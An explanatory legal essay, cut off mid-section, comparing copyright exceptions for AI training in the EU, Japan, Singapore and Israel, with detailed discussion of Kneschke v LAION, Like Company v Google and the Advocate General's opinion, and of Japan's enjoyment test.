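# Copyright exceptions for AI training and competition between countries over where models are trained

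## How training copies works, and why the place matters

To train an AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, a developer copies very large numbers of texts, images or recordings, many of which are under copyright. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over who may copy their works, but national laws contain copyright exceptions, which allow some uses without the owner's permission. Some newer exceptions cover text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text, images or data to find patterns, and many laws treat AI training as a form of TDM. The EU, Japan and Singapore have TDM exceptions that companies can use, the UK has a narrower one for non-commercial research, and the United States and Israel rely on a general doctrine called fair use.

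Because these rules differ, the same training run can be lawful in one country and infringing in another. Developers can also place servers almost anywhere. In *Location Is All You Need*, the intellectual property lawyer Rättzén (2024) argued that a developer could therefore do its copying where the law permits it, then sell the finished model in countries where the same copying would have infringed. How far this strategy works depends on which training steps make copies, and where.

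### One article, from website to chatbot

In Hungary, the press publisher Like Company sued Google Ireland after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a user a detailed summary of its article about a celebrity's plan to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), separated three issues: the copying during training, the status of the trained model, and the chatbot's output.

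What Google did with the article is in dispute, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a data organisation with storage in Germany collects the article, a Californian developer trains a model on rented servers in Japan, and people in Hungary use the resulting chatbot.

**Scraping and storage.** In Germany, the data organisation makes the first copy when its crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests the article from the publisher's server and saves what it receives. Developers often start from collections that others have scraped. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), scraped collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, made up 82% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Many developers describe such material as "publicly available", which means only that a crawler could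 reach it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) explains that people who assemble a dataset are direct copiers under US law because they chose their sources, whether or not they knew that a particular work was under copyright.

**Cleaning.** The organisation then removes "next" buttons, like counts and other text with little training value, sometimes including the name of the author or owner. Each version it saves is another copy, also made in Germany. Filtering may also remove the whole article. The LAION-5B team, which built a dataset of captioned images, discarded about 90% of its original 50 billion image-text pairs. However, the U.S. Copyright Office considers later deletion irrelevant to whether the earlier copying infringed.

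**Conversion to tokens.** The article crosses a border when the developer downloads the cleaned dataset to its servers in Japan. By downloading it, the developer makes a new copy. Software then converts the text to tokens, numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The result looks nothing like a news story, but Rättzén points out that copyright law does not require a copy to be readable by a person, and that even an encrypted file can infringe.

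**Training.** The developer moves the tokens to fast storage and feeds them to the model in batches. For each position in the article, the model predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, to make the right answer more likely. The developer makes the storage copies in Japan, and these are ordinary copies. The copies in working memory may be too short-lived to count in some countries. US courts have treated a program that stayed in memory long enough for a technician to inspect it as a copy, but not a video buffer that held each fragment for 1.2 seconds, so the threshold is somewhere between the two. This makes little practical difference, since the longer-lived copies exist anyway.

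Experts disagree about whether the **finished weights** contain a copy at all. Some AI companies told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, only statistical relationships. Publishers answered with examples of models reproducing their works. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reconciles the two positions: learned patterns may be very abstract or very specific, and a specific enough pattern is the training text itself. Lawyers and engineers use the term memorisation for a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training works exactly or nearly exactly. Memorisation matters a great deal to a developer that trains abroad. If the model has memorised the dolphin article, the weights in Japan may be another copy of it, and anyone who downloads them to a computer in Hungary may make one there. If it has not, none of the publisher's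 protected text travels with the model.

**Answers to users.** A chatbot can reproduce the article from its weights, or it can fetch the web page when a user asks and pass the text to the model. The second method, retrieval-augmented generation, makes a fresh copy on the servers that run the chatbot, which may be in yet another country. It need not involve training on the article, so a summary of the dolphin article is weak evidence that Google trained on it. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, criticised the Hungarian court's questions for failing to distinguish between chatbots, language models and search engines, and for mixing training with display. Hacker attributes the copy in the answer to the company that provides the chatbot, because its system fixes and delivers the text, even though a user asked for it.

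*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the copies Anthropic made in developing the models behind its Claude chatbot. Book authors had sued the company, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and bought and scanned millions of printed ones, for a permanent central library. Anthropic made a working copy of each book it selected for training, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenised copy that it copied repeatedly during training. It conceded that even estimating the total would be impractical. The court also assumed, without deciding, that the trained models held compressed copies. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and the court noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public.

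The order also treated building the library and training the models as separate uses, and reached different results for pirated library copies and for training copies. Lawful training does not necessarily make the earlier acquisition of the works lawful, so moving only the training to another country may not resolve legal problems with how the works were acquired.

### Reproduction, exceptions and the three-step test

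The legal basis for nearly all of this is the right of reproduction, the owner's exclusive right to copy the work. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, grants it for copying "in any manner or form". EU law extends it to temporary or partial copies, and the Court of Justice has held that an eleven-word extract can count as a partial copy if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. In 1996 the states negotiating a newer copyright treaty agreed a statement that storing a protected work digitally is reproduction. Rattzén notes that the statement is not strictly binding, but national laws are consistent with it.

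Hacker argues that software has to copy a text, at least briefly, before it can break it into tokens. This is a reply to the objection that training only observes patterns, much as a person reads a book, and that nobody needs a licence to read. I find no serious answer to Hacker's point in the American debate either. Most of those who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed, or did not dispute, that collecting and preparing a dataset involves reproduction.

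The harder disputes are about exceptions, which come in two designs. A closed exception specifies in advance who may copy, for what purpose, and from what source. A developer can check these conditions before it starts, but they may predate the technology, as several TDM exceptions predate generative AI. An open standard, such as fair use in the US, leaves the decision to a court after the copying has happened. US judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. An open standard can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, but it brings years of uncertainty.

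The two designs overlap. Japan's exception, for instance, is a specific rule with an open-ended limit on harm to copyright owners. In *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, Sag and Yu (2025) surveyed many countries and found that the debate has moved from whether the law should allow unlicensed training at all to under what circumstances it should.

Treaties restrict how generous a country may be. The Berne Convention sets a three-step test for exceptions to the reproduction right, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, applies a similar test to exclusive rights more generally:

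1. An exception must cover only certain special cases.
2. It must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work.
3. It must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or other right holder.

An exception has to pass all three steps of the test. The test binds governments rather than developers, so it mainly limits how far a country could loosen its law to attract AI companies.

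### Territoriality

There is no worldwide copyright, so the publisher of the dolphin article holds separate national rights. Under the principle of territoriality, each country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. In the invented example, German law governs the crawler's copy and Japanese law governs the copies on the training servers. Hungarian law becomes relevant when the chatbot serves people in Hungary. The developer's engineers gave their instructions from California, and courts have not agreed on how much such instructions matter when the copying happens abroad.

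Defendants already use the location of training as a defence. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, Stability AI pleaded that its staff had done the training work outside the UK and had not downloaded or stored any images in the UK.

People often confuse two claims about the effects of territorial copyright law. The first is that developers engage in regulatory arbitrage, which here means moving training or data collection to a place with a more lenient law. The second is that governments engage in jurisdictional competition, which means changing their law to attract or keep an activity. Either can happen without the other. A company might move its training to Singapore even though Singapore's parliament didn't write its law to attract that company, and a government might loosen its copyright law for fear of losing AI firms that had no intention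 of leaving.

Arbitrage and competition also require different evidence. Evidence of arbitrage would be a developer that chose a training site for its copyright law, when cheap electricity or available chips did not already explain the choice. To show competition, one would need evidence that a government changed its law in response to rules elsewhere. Lobbying blurs the distinction because companies can use predictions of arbitrage to argue that a government should keep its law permissive. Qualcomm, a chipmaker with an interest in the outcome, told the U.S. Copyright Office that restrictive or uncertain US law would create unavoidable incentives to develop AI tools in other countries. Rättzén, who takes the risk of relocation seriously, wrote in 2024 that no such relocation had yet occurred.

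### What a developer can move

A developer can collect data, train a model and sell it in different countries. Collection is the easiest to relocate, since a crawler can fetch a Hungarian web page from almost any country and the copy is made wherever the data is stored. But if the developer later downloads the dataset in its home country, it makes a new copy there, and the lenient law under which the data was collected does not cover that copy.

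Training needs large computing clusters, which limits where it can be done, though a developer can rent capacity abroad without moving its staff. Moving the training does not change which country's law applies to copies already made. In the example, the data organisation's copy in Germany remains subject to German law even if every later step in Japan is lawful.

Sale is different, because the customers stay where they are. A developer that keeps its model out of Hungary gives up the Hungarian market, so regulators find it attractive to attach duties to sale. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that copyright law regulates training based on where it occurs, whereas the EU's AI Act applies to models made available in the EU. A duty like the AI Act's is a market-access condition, which applies to anyone who offers the product in a country, wherever they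 made it.

A developer that wants to benefit from a lenient copyright law and still sell in stricter countries therefore has to do its copying in the lenient country. It also has to avoid exporting an infringing copy in the model's weights and breaching any conditions on sale that cover how the model was trained.

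## The European Union's exception with an opt-out

The EU's rules on text and data mining (TDM) are in its 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, so national courts apply national provisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settles what the directive means. Article 3 allows copying for TDM in scientific research. Article 4 allows it for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the copyright owner has opted out. A company that trains a model in the EU without licences therefore depends on Article 4.

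### The conditions of Articles 3 and 4

| Condition | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Keeping the copies | As long as research needs them, including to check results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining needs them |
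| Owner's opt-out | No effect | Ends the exception for that work |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Can be enforceable |

Under Article 3, a research organisation has to work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. It may still cooperate with companies, and companies may later use what it produces. The European Copyright Society (2025) said that the commercial use of models trained for scientific research needs closer study. If a university trains a model under Article 3, copyright owners cannot opt out, so a company that then sold the model would benefit from works whose owners had refused commercial training.

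Neither article defines lawful access. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the directive, mentions subscriptions, open-access policies and content that is freely available online. The European Copyright Society's *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms* points out that EU copyright law elsewhere uses "lawful acquirer", "lawful user", "lawful use" and "lawful source", and that these terms determine when someone can rely on an exception. A news article on an open website is an easy case. A page that anyone can read but whose terms of use forbid bots is harder to classify, as is a copy that a third party posted without permission.

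Article 4's time limit on keeping copies could matter to developers that reuse their data. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, describes the rule as allowing copies to be kept only as long as text and data mining requires. A developer that keeps a cleaned dataset for its next model can argue that it is still mining the data. That argument would be much weaker for a permanent general-purpose library like the one Anthropic built from scanned and pirated books.

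The directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3, but this rule does not cover Article 4. A database publisher can therefore sell a company a subscription that forbids mining, but it cannot enforce the same clause against a university doing research. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a publisher with an open website still needs an opt-out that applies to everyone.

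Both exceptions cover making copies and extracting material from databases, but neither allows the miner to publish the copies or give them to others. This is one reason some dataset makers distribute lists of links and leave users to download the works themselves.

### How an owner opts out

Article 4 requires owners to reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content on the open web. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), published in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, examines what "expressly" means, who counts as a right holder, and what is appropriate or machine-readable. A recital adds to the difficulty by listing a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means, although those terms are written for people to read.

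The most common method of opting out is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The operator can address all crawlers or name particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. The file does not block crawlers, so it works only if their owners respect it. A publisher can refuse training and stay in Google's search results by disallowing the name Google-Extended in the file. This name does not belong to a separate crawler. Google's ordinary crawler still fetches the page for search, but Google promises not to use the page to train Gemini models.

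Other methods include terms of use, metadata inside an image or document, and the TDM Reservation Protocol, a format for reserving rights on a site and linking to a licensing offer. With so many methods, an owner can easily choose one that a particular developer does not check. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reported a shared robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Publishers would then not have to track each company's crawler names. The signal covers only training and does not stop a chatbot from fetching a page to answer a question. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has been working since 2025 on a common vocabulary for such preferences. The European Commission has also consulted on which opt-out protocols developers should recognise.

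A common signal would not solve the problem of copies hosted by others. A robots.txt entry applies to a web address, and an author's works usually appear at many addresses the author does not control. An illustrator whose drawing appears on a newspaper's website cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt. If a fan reposts the drawing on a forum, the newspaper's opt-out does not apply there. An opt-out in the image file's metadata would stay with the copy, but many sites remove metadata from uploads.

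Blocking crawlers by name leaves out any that the publisher doesn't list. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot may still find its articles in OpenAI's training data, because OpenAI can download them from Common Crawl. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome* (2024), an Amsterdam court held that publishers that had blocked several named AI crawlers had not validly opted out against a news-monitoring company whose crawler was not on the list. An opt-out also comes too late for datasets already collected, and a copyright owner can rarely see whether a developer respected it.

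Large publishers can employ someone to manage their opt-outs, but *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), a submission from the European Pirate Party, calls the opt-out an unrealistic burden on individual creators. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but agrees that it needs standard machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid. Critics and defenders of the opt-out have fairly similar complaints about how it works in practice.

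### Kneschke v LAION

Courts in Hamburg have dealt with several of these problems in one case about a photograph. In 2021, LAION, the Hamburg non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset, downloaded a watermarked preview of a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. Its software checked that the picture matched its caption and recorded the caption and a link. LAION did not distribute the picture itself. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade using automated programs to download or scrape its content. Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

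The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup third trimester of 2024* (2024) described the ruling as probably the first in the EU on the directive's TDM exceptions. The court relied on the German provision that implements Article 3. It treated building a dataset as scientific research because researchers could later use the dataset to gain knowledge, and it gave weight to LAION's free publication of the dataset. Kneschke argued that AI companies had ties to LAION and used its data commercially. The court held that later commercial use did not matter, and that Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results.

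Article 3 has no opt-out, so the agency's terms could not change the outcome. The judges commented on them anyway, and were inclined to accept a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable if the technology available at the time of the copying could interpret it.

On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, but it took a stricter view of opt-outs. It held that both the research exception and the general exception in Article 4 covered the download. For Article 4, it had to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation. According to the law firm Garrigues, the court took "machine-readable" to mean that automated systems must be able to find, interpret and apply a reservation reliably. Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could do this with terms written in ordinary prose. The case is now before the Federal Court of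 Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

The appeal ruling is more useful to companies, which could not have relied on the research exception but could make the same copies under Article 4 if the only objection was a sentence in a website's terms. This protection may not last, because both courts looked at the technology available when the copying took place. In the appeal court's view, the agency's sentence was too hard for crawlers to interpret in 2021, but a language model can easily interpret it today. Neither court had to decide whether Article 4 covers training itself, because LAION built a dataset and did not train a model on Kneschke's photograph.

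### Like Company v Google

That question reached the Court of Justice through the Hungarian dispute over the dolphin article. Like Company earns advertising revenue from several websites, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. It claims that Google infringed its rights through Google's chatbot between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the same directive and does not claim copyright in the articles. This separate right lets publishers control how online services use their publications. Article 4 is an exception to both this right and copyright.

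The company published the dolphin article in July 2023. A user later asked Gemini to summarise it, naming the website and the subject. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported public criticism of the project, none of which was in the article. The answer shows that Gemini can invent details about a news story, but it is poor evidence that Google copied the article.

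The Budapest Regional Court referred its four questions on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two concern training and two the chatbot's answers. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reported that the European Commission and several member states presented arguments at the hearing. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate.

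Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026) gives two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. An answer about training would therefore not help the Hungarian court decide the case. On this view, a publisher challenging training would have to rely on copyright and would need some evidence that the developer used its works.

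Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discussed training anyway for the sake of completeness, but warned that his views on the hypothetical matters were sometimes provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. He first considered whether EU law can protect copyright owners against training outside the EU. He then concluded that training language models on protected works involves reproduction, so developers need an exception. After examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, he found that it generally permits this copying.

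The wording of the EU's copyright directive gives considerable support to the view that AI training counts as text and data mining (TDM). The directive's definition of TDM covers "any automated analytical technique" that generates information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Training adjusts a model's weights to reflect statistical patterns in text. To exclude training from the definition, a reader would have to add a condition, such as that the patterns must not be used to produce new text.

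According to Cornelißen, Szpunar put two limits on this permission. Developers must have lawful access to the works, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and they may not circumvent technical protection. Because lawful access is a condition of the Article 4 exception, a developer that takes books from a pirate site has no exception for the copies it makes in training either. Piracy would therefore be more damaging to a developer in the EU than it was to Anthropic in California, where the judge considered the pirated library separately from the training.

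Developers must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a usual method and named Google-Extended. He thought even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably process them, which is close to the Hamburg appeal court's test. Both tests leave room for argument about which crawlers count. A simple crawler cannot interpret legal prose, but a developer willing to pay for the computing could run a language model on every site's terms. If courts consider only the crawlers that developers already use, developers would have little reason to build better ones.

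### The three-step test and the value of a licence

A broad reading of Article 4 also has to pass the three-step test, which the directive applies to its TDM exceptions. Szpunar found that TDM for training is a special case, does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the works, and does not unreasonably prejudice their owners.

His second and third findings are the most open to challenge, because some owners already sell training licences. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) examines the opinion's claims about markets. Szpunar acknowledged that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He also wrote that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect against competition as such. The argument from transaction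 costs is strong for the open web, because a developer would struggle to find and pay the owner of every page in a web-scale dataset. It is weaker for a newspaper group or a record company, which can license a large catalogue in one contract.

Existing licences are hard to use as evidence for or against a broader exception. Developers pay for them partly because they might otherwise infringe, so a broader exception would shrink the market that owners point to as proof of harm. Some developers also pay for things that no copyright exception provides, such as clean files, archives behind a paywall or regular updates. The opt-out reduces the conflict between the exception and licensing, since an owner who wants to sell licences can reserve the work and negotiate. This depends on opt-outs working for copies on other people's websites, and on owners having enough bargaining power to get a price.

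Schrepel's main objection concerns bargaining power. Szpunar wrote that publishers have a strong bargaining position with chatbot providers, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if the deal fails. A chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another, but a publisher that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from the search engine that sends it most of its readers. Szpunar also noted in the opinion that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that rest on claims about the market. Of these, 18 cited no source and none cited a competition authority, although five authorities had examined dealings between publishers and AI companies or Google since 2020.

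This criticism is convincing for chatbots that fetch live articles, which is what Szpunar was discussing when he described publishers' position as strong. It is less convincing for training, because Google-Extended lets a publisher refuse training without leaving search. Schrepel's point about substitutes still applies. Leaving out one publisher will hardly affect a model trained on hundreds of other news sites, so most publishers can refuse training but can't charge much for permission. Owners of very large or unusual collections are better placed to charge.

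Governments could try to correct this without changing Article 4. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar gave an opinion on a Belgian law that creates a negotiation procedure between press publishers and online services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises his view that a member state may have an authority supervise such negotiations and may require services to disclose the information needed to set a price. He also says that publishers must remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and that neither side can be forced to sign. Disclosure might help publishers judge what their articles are worth, but services would keep their main advantage, which is that they can refuse a deal.

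### Was Article 4 meant for generative AI?

Some scholars object to Szpunar's starting point. In *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle*, Dornis and Stober (2024) argued that TDM extracts information about works, whereas generative training also takes in the way authors express themselves, and that lawmakers in 2019 did not have this technology in mind. Lucchi (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a study for the European Parliament, also found a mismatch between generative training and exceptions designed for other uses. Like Company made a version of this argument in court, claiming that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and does not serve legitimate scientific research, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*.

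The research argument is weak, because only Article 3 requires a research purpose. The historical argument is better but probably not decisive. Few people in 2019 expected chatbots that could write an essay, but lawmakers chose a definition that does not depend on a particular technology. In 2024 they passed the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. The AI Act cannot prove what lawmakers intended in 2019, but a court that reads the two laws together has good reason to side with Szpunar.

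The distinction between information and expression may be more durable if it is confined to memorisation. Even if Article 4 covers analysis, a developer may have difficulty explaining why it should also cover a model that stores a song and can reproduce it. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court drew roughly this line. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a doctrinal article about the Hungarian case, also treats training and output separately. It argues that training may involve reproduction and that public chatbots may also communicate works to the public.

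Other scholars would give developers more freedom than Szpunar does. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and is not reproduction as such, and that even if it were, Article 4 would allow it unless rightsholders had validly opted out. The first argument must still account for the ordinary copies that developers make before training starts, while the second leads to the same result as Szpunar's opinion. The European Copyright Society is more worried about the consequences of a hasty judgment, which it warned could leave Europe with a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service while creators' consent and revenue sharing remain unresolved.

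Szpunar's answer on chatbot output is less favourable to Google. He advised that a chatbot can infringe the press publishers' right if it reaches an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or if its answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, so Like Company could lose even if the Court accepts the whole opinion.

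The opinion does not bind the Court, but its judges usually follow such opinions. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. AFP's *IA* (2026) predicted a ruling within about six months of the opinion. If the judges accept that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not answer them, and Szpunar's reading of Article 4 would remain influential but not become settled law.

### The Commission's review

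The Commission may reopen the rules before the Court has settled them. It is reviewing the 2019 directive, and in 2026 it asked for evidence on "a targeted initiative for a better copyright environment", as the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) calls it in the title of its response. By August, respondents were treating targeted legislation as something that would accompany the review.

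CCIA Europe wants the Commission to keep Article 4 and avoid frequent changes. It cites research in which restricting training to public-domain data halved performance on complex reasoning. That restriction is far harsher than the changes most critics of Article 4 want, such as a better opt-out or a payment scheme, which would still let developers train on the open web or licensed works. The research is therefore of little use in judging those changes. Biga more usefully frames the choice as a trade-off between easier access to data and direct benefits for its owners, since no rule maximises both. Biga adds that copyright still applies to what models produce even under a liberal rule on training, so the law can also protect owners at that stage. Unlike CCIA Europe, the European Pirates asked the Commission to look again at certain categories of commercial training.

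## Broad permissions in Japan, Singapore and Israel

Statutes in Japan and Singapore let companies copy works for AI training without permission. Israel has no such statute, but its Justice Ministry said in a 2022 opinion that fair use usually covers training. None of the three countries gives copyright owners an opt-out like the one in EU law. Developers are largely free to train on text from the open web in these countries, but each country sets conditions that some developers would not meet.

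### Japan's enjoyment test

Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, explains that Japan adopted the world's first text and data mining (TDM) exception in 2009. In 2018 parliament replaced it with a broader one, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which took effect at the start of 2019. Ueno is a law professor at Waseda University and sat on the government committee that later interpreted that article for AI.

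Article 30-4 allows anyone to use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy, or let someone else enjoy, "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". The article gives data analysis as an example and defines it as the statistical analysis of language, sounds, images or other elements from a large number of works.

Enjoying a work, in this sense, means getting the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that people read, watch or listen for. Copyright owners earn money from people who want that satisfaction. A company that copies a painting to test a new camera is not seeking that satisfaction, so the painter normally loses no sale. The same reasoning applies to a company that extracts statistics from thousands of novels.

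Ueno considers this exception more robust than those of other countries. Both companies and universities can use it, copyright owners cannot opt out, and the person copying needs neither lawful access nor a lawful copy. A Japanese dataset maker can also, in principle, supply the works themselves to other people for analysis, whereas the EU's exceptions do not let a miner pass copies on to others.

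Apart from the enjoyment test, the main limit is a proviso that withdraws the exception if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The proviso is close to the third step of the three-step test.

Lawmakers chose this wording before ChatGPT existed, and by 2023 both creators and developers were worried about what it meant for generative AI. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, an expert committee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs took up the question so that people would not have to wait for court precedents to accumulate. The committee received 24,938 public comments on its draft and published its guidance, which does not bind courts, on 15 March 2024.

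In the committee's view, a developer loses the exception if any of its purposes is enjoyment of the copied works, even if its main purpose is analysis. For example, a developer loses it by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) in order to make it output protected parts of the works in that dataset, for instance through deliberate overtraining. Only enjoyment of the copied works counts, so a developer that hopes people will enjoy the new pictures its model makes can still rely on Article 30-4.

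A court would have to infer the developer's purpose from evidence, and the committee discussed how much a model's later output can prove. Some outputs that reproduce training works do not normally show that the developer wanted them. If such outputs occur "remarkably frequently", a court may treat this as one sign of an enjoyment purpose. A December 2023 draft lacked the word "remarkably". The committee added it after Ueno objected that companies might otherwise think they would lose the exception unless they took measures against frequent reproduction. Reproduction that users deliberately provoke with their prompts does not count against the developer.

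This is lenient towards developers whose models memorise works by accident. It still leaves some uncertainty, because developers copy the works before anyone knows how their models will behave.

Some Japanese lawyers think the committee was too strict. Matsushita (松下, 2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("On applying Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to machine learning"), argues that no human perceives the works during machine learning, so nobody can have the purpose of enjoying them. On this view, copyright owners would lose nothing, because they could still sue over infringing output. Ueno defends the committee by citing Article 47-5, which allows services that analyse data to show small parts of works alongside their results, and to make copies in preparation for this. If Article 30-4 already covered copying for the purpose of showing the works, the separate permission for preparatory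 copies would be largely unnecessary. I think Ueno's is the better reading of the two articles together, though Matsushita is right that most disputes will start with an output.

### One artist, databases and pirate sites

The committee spent much of its time on **training that imitates one artist**, such as fine-tuning an image model on a single illustrator's drawings. Copyright does not protect a style, so a new picture in the same style does not infringe. But a small collection by one person may also share protected elements, such as a recurring character with a distinctive design. A developer who trains the model to output those elements has an enjoyment purpose and loses the exception. Teaching material from AXIES, a Japanese association of universities, lists this among the uses that require permission.

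The committee disagreed about a model that copies only an illustrator's style. Such a model could produce thousands of cheap substitutes and take away the illustrator's commissions. The prevailing view was that this loss does not trigger the proviso, because copyright never protected illustrators from imitation of their style. A minority answered that the proviso refers to the owner's "interests", which could cover more than losses from infringement. Ueno reports that this is the only passage where the committee put a minority view in the main text instead of a footnote.

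Ueno sides with the majority and compares style imitation to reverse engineering. Everyone accepts that Article 30-4 lets a programmer copy a rival's software to study it. If the programmer then writes a competing program using only unprotected ideas, the rival may lose sales, but it would be odd to say that this made the earlier study unlawful. Ueno also worries that the minority's view would discourage specialised models. The comparison is a good one, although an image model can replace an illustrator faster than a programmer who studies one rival product can replace its maker. The majority's reading gives illustrators no copyright claim against being replaced in this way, which is the harm many of them fear most.

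**Databases sold for analysis** are the clearest case where the proviso applies. The 2009 exception expressly excluded databases made for people who analyze data, and the government treats the proviso as continuing that rule. Copying such a database without paying would deprive its maker of a sale.

The committee extended this to newspapers and academic publishers that show articles on a website and also sell access to them in a database ready for analysis. A developer that scrapes the website to avoid paying may fall under the proviso. The proviso may also apply if the publisher does not yet sell such a database but seems likely to, and the developer circumvents technical measures against training crawlers. A robots.txt entry can therefore matter in Japan as evidence that a publisher plans to sell a database, but it is not an opt-out, because the committee rejected the idea that an owner's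 objection alone removes a work from the exception.

Ueno interprets this part of the guidance narrowly. The publisher's collection must be creative in its selection or arrangement to count as a protected database, and it must be organised for analysis. An ordinary article archive does not qualify just because the publisher offers a mining licence. The scraped material must also reproduce what is creative about the database, such as the newspaper's choice of which events to cover. Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, and the exception still covers the individual articles.

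In July 2024 the Agency published a checklist telling owners that they could legally prevent training on their works by making sure that a collection containing them was on sale as a training dataset. Ueno warns that this is misleading, because the owner of an individual work would still have no claim. In practice the proviso helps publishers that sell data products but does little for bloggers or freelance journalists.

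Japan differs most from the EU in its treatment of pirated sources. Article 30-4 has no lawful access condition, so a developer does not lose the exception simply because its source was illegal. *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント* ("Key points of the approach to AI and copyright"), a Japanese summary of the guidance, warns that a developer that knowingly trains on pirated copies is more likely to be liable as an infringer. This would matter most if the model later reproduced a pirated book and a court had to decide whether the user or the developer was responsible. Training on a shadow library in Japan is therefore risky, but the developer's legal position on the training copies alone is better than it would be in the EU.

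### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

In August 2025, Japan's largest newspapers sued Perplexity, a US company whose AI search engine answers questions by summarising web pages. Yomiuri sued first, on 7 August. It sought about 2.17 billion yen over the alleged use of more than 100,000 articles, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025). Nikkei and Asahi followed on 26 August, each seeking 2.2 billion yen (about $15 million), according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025).

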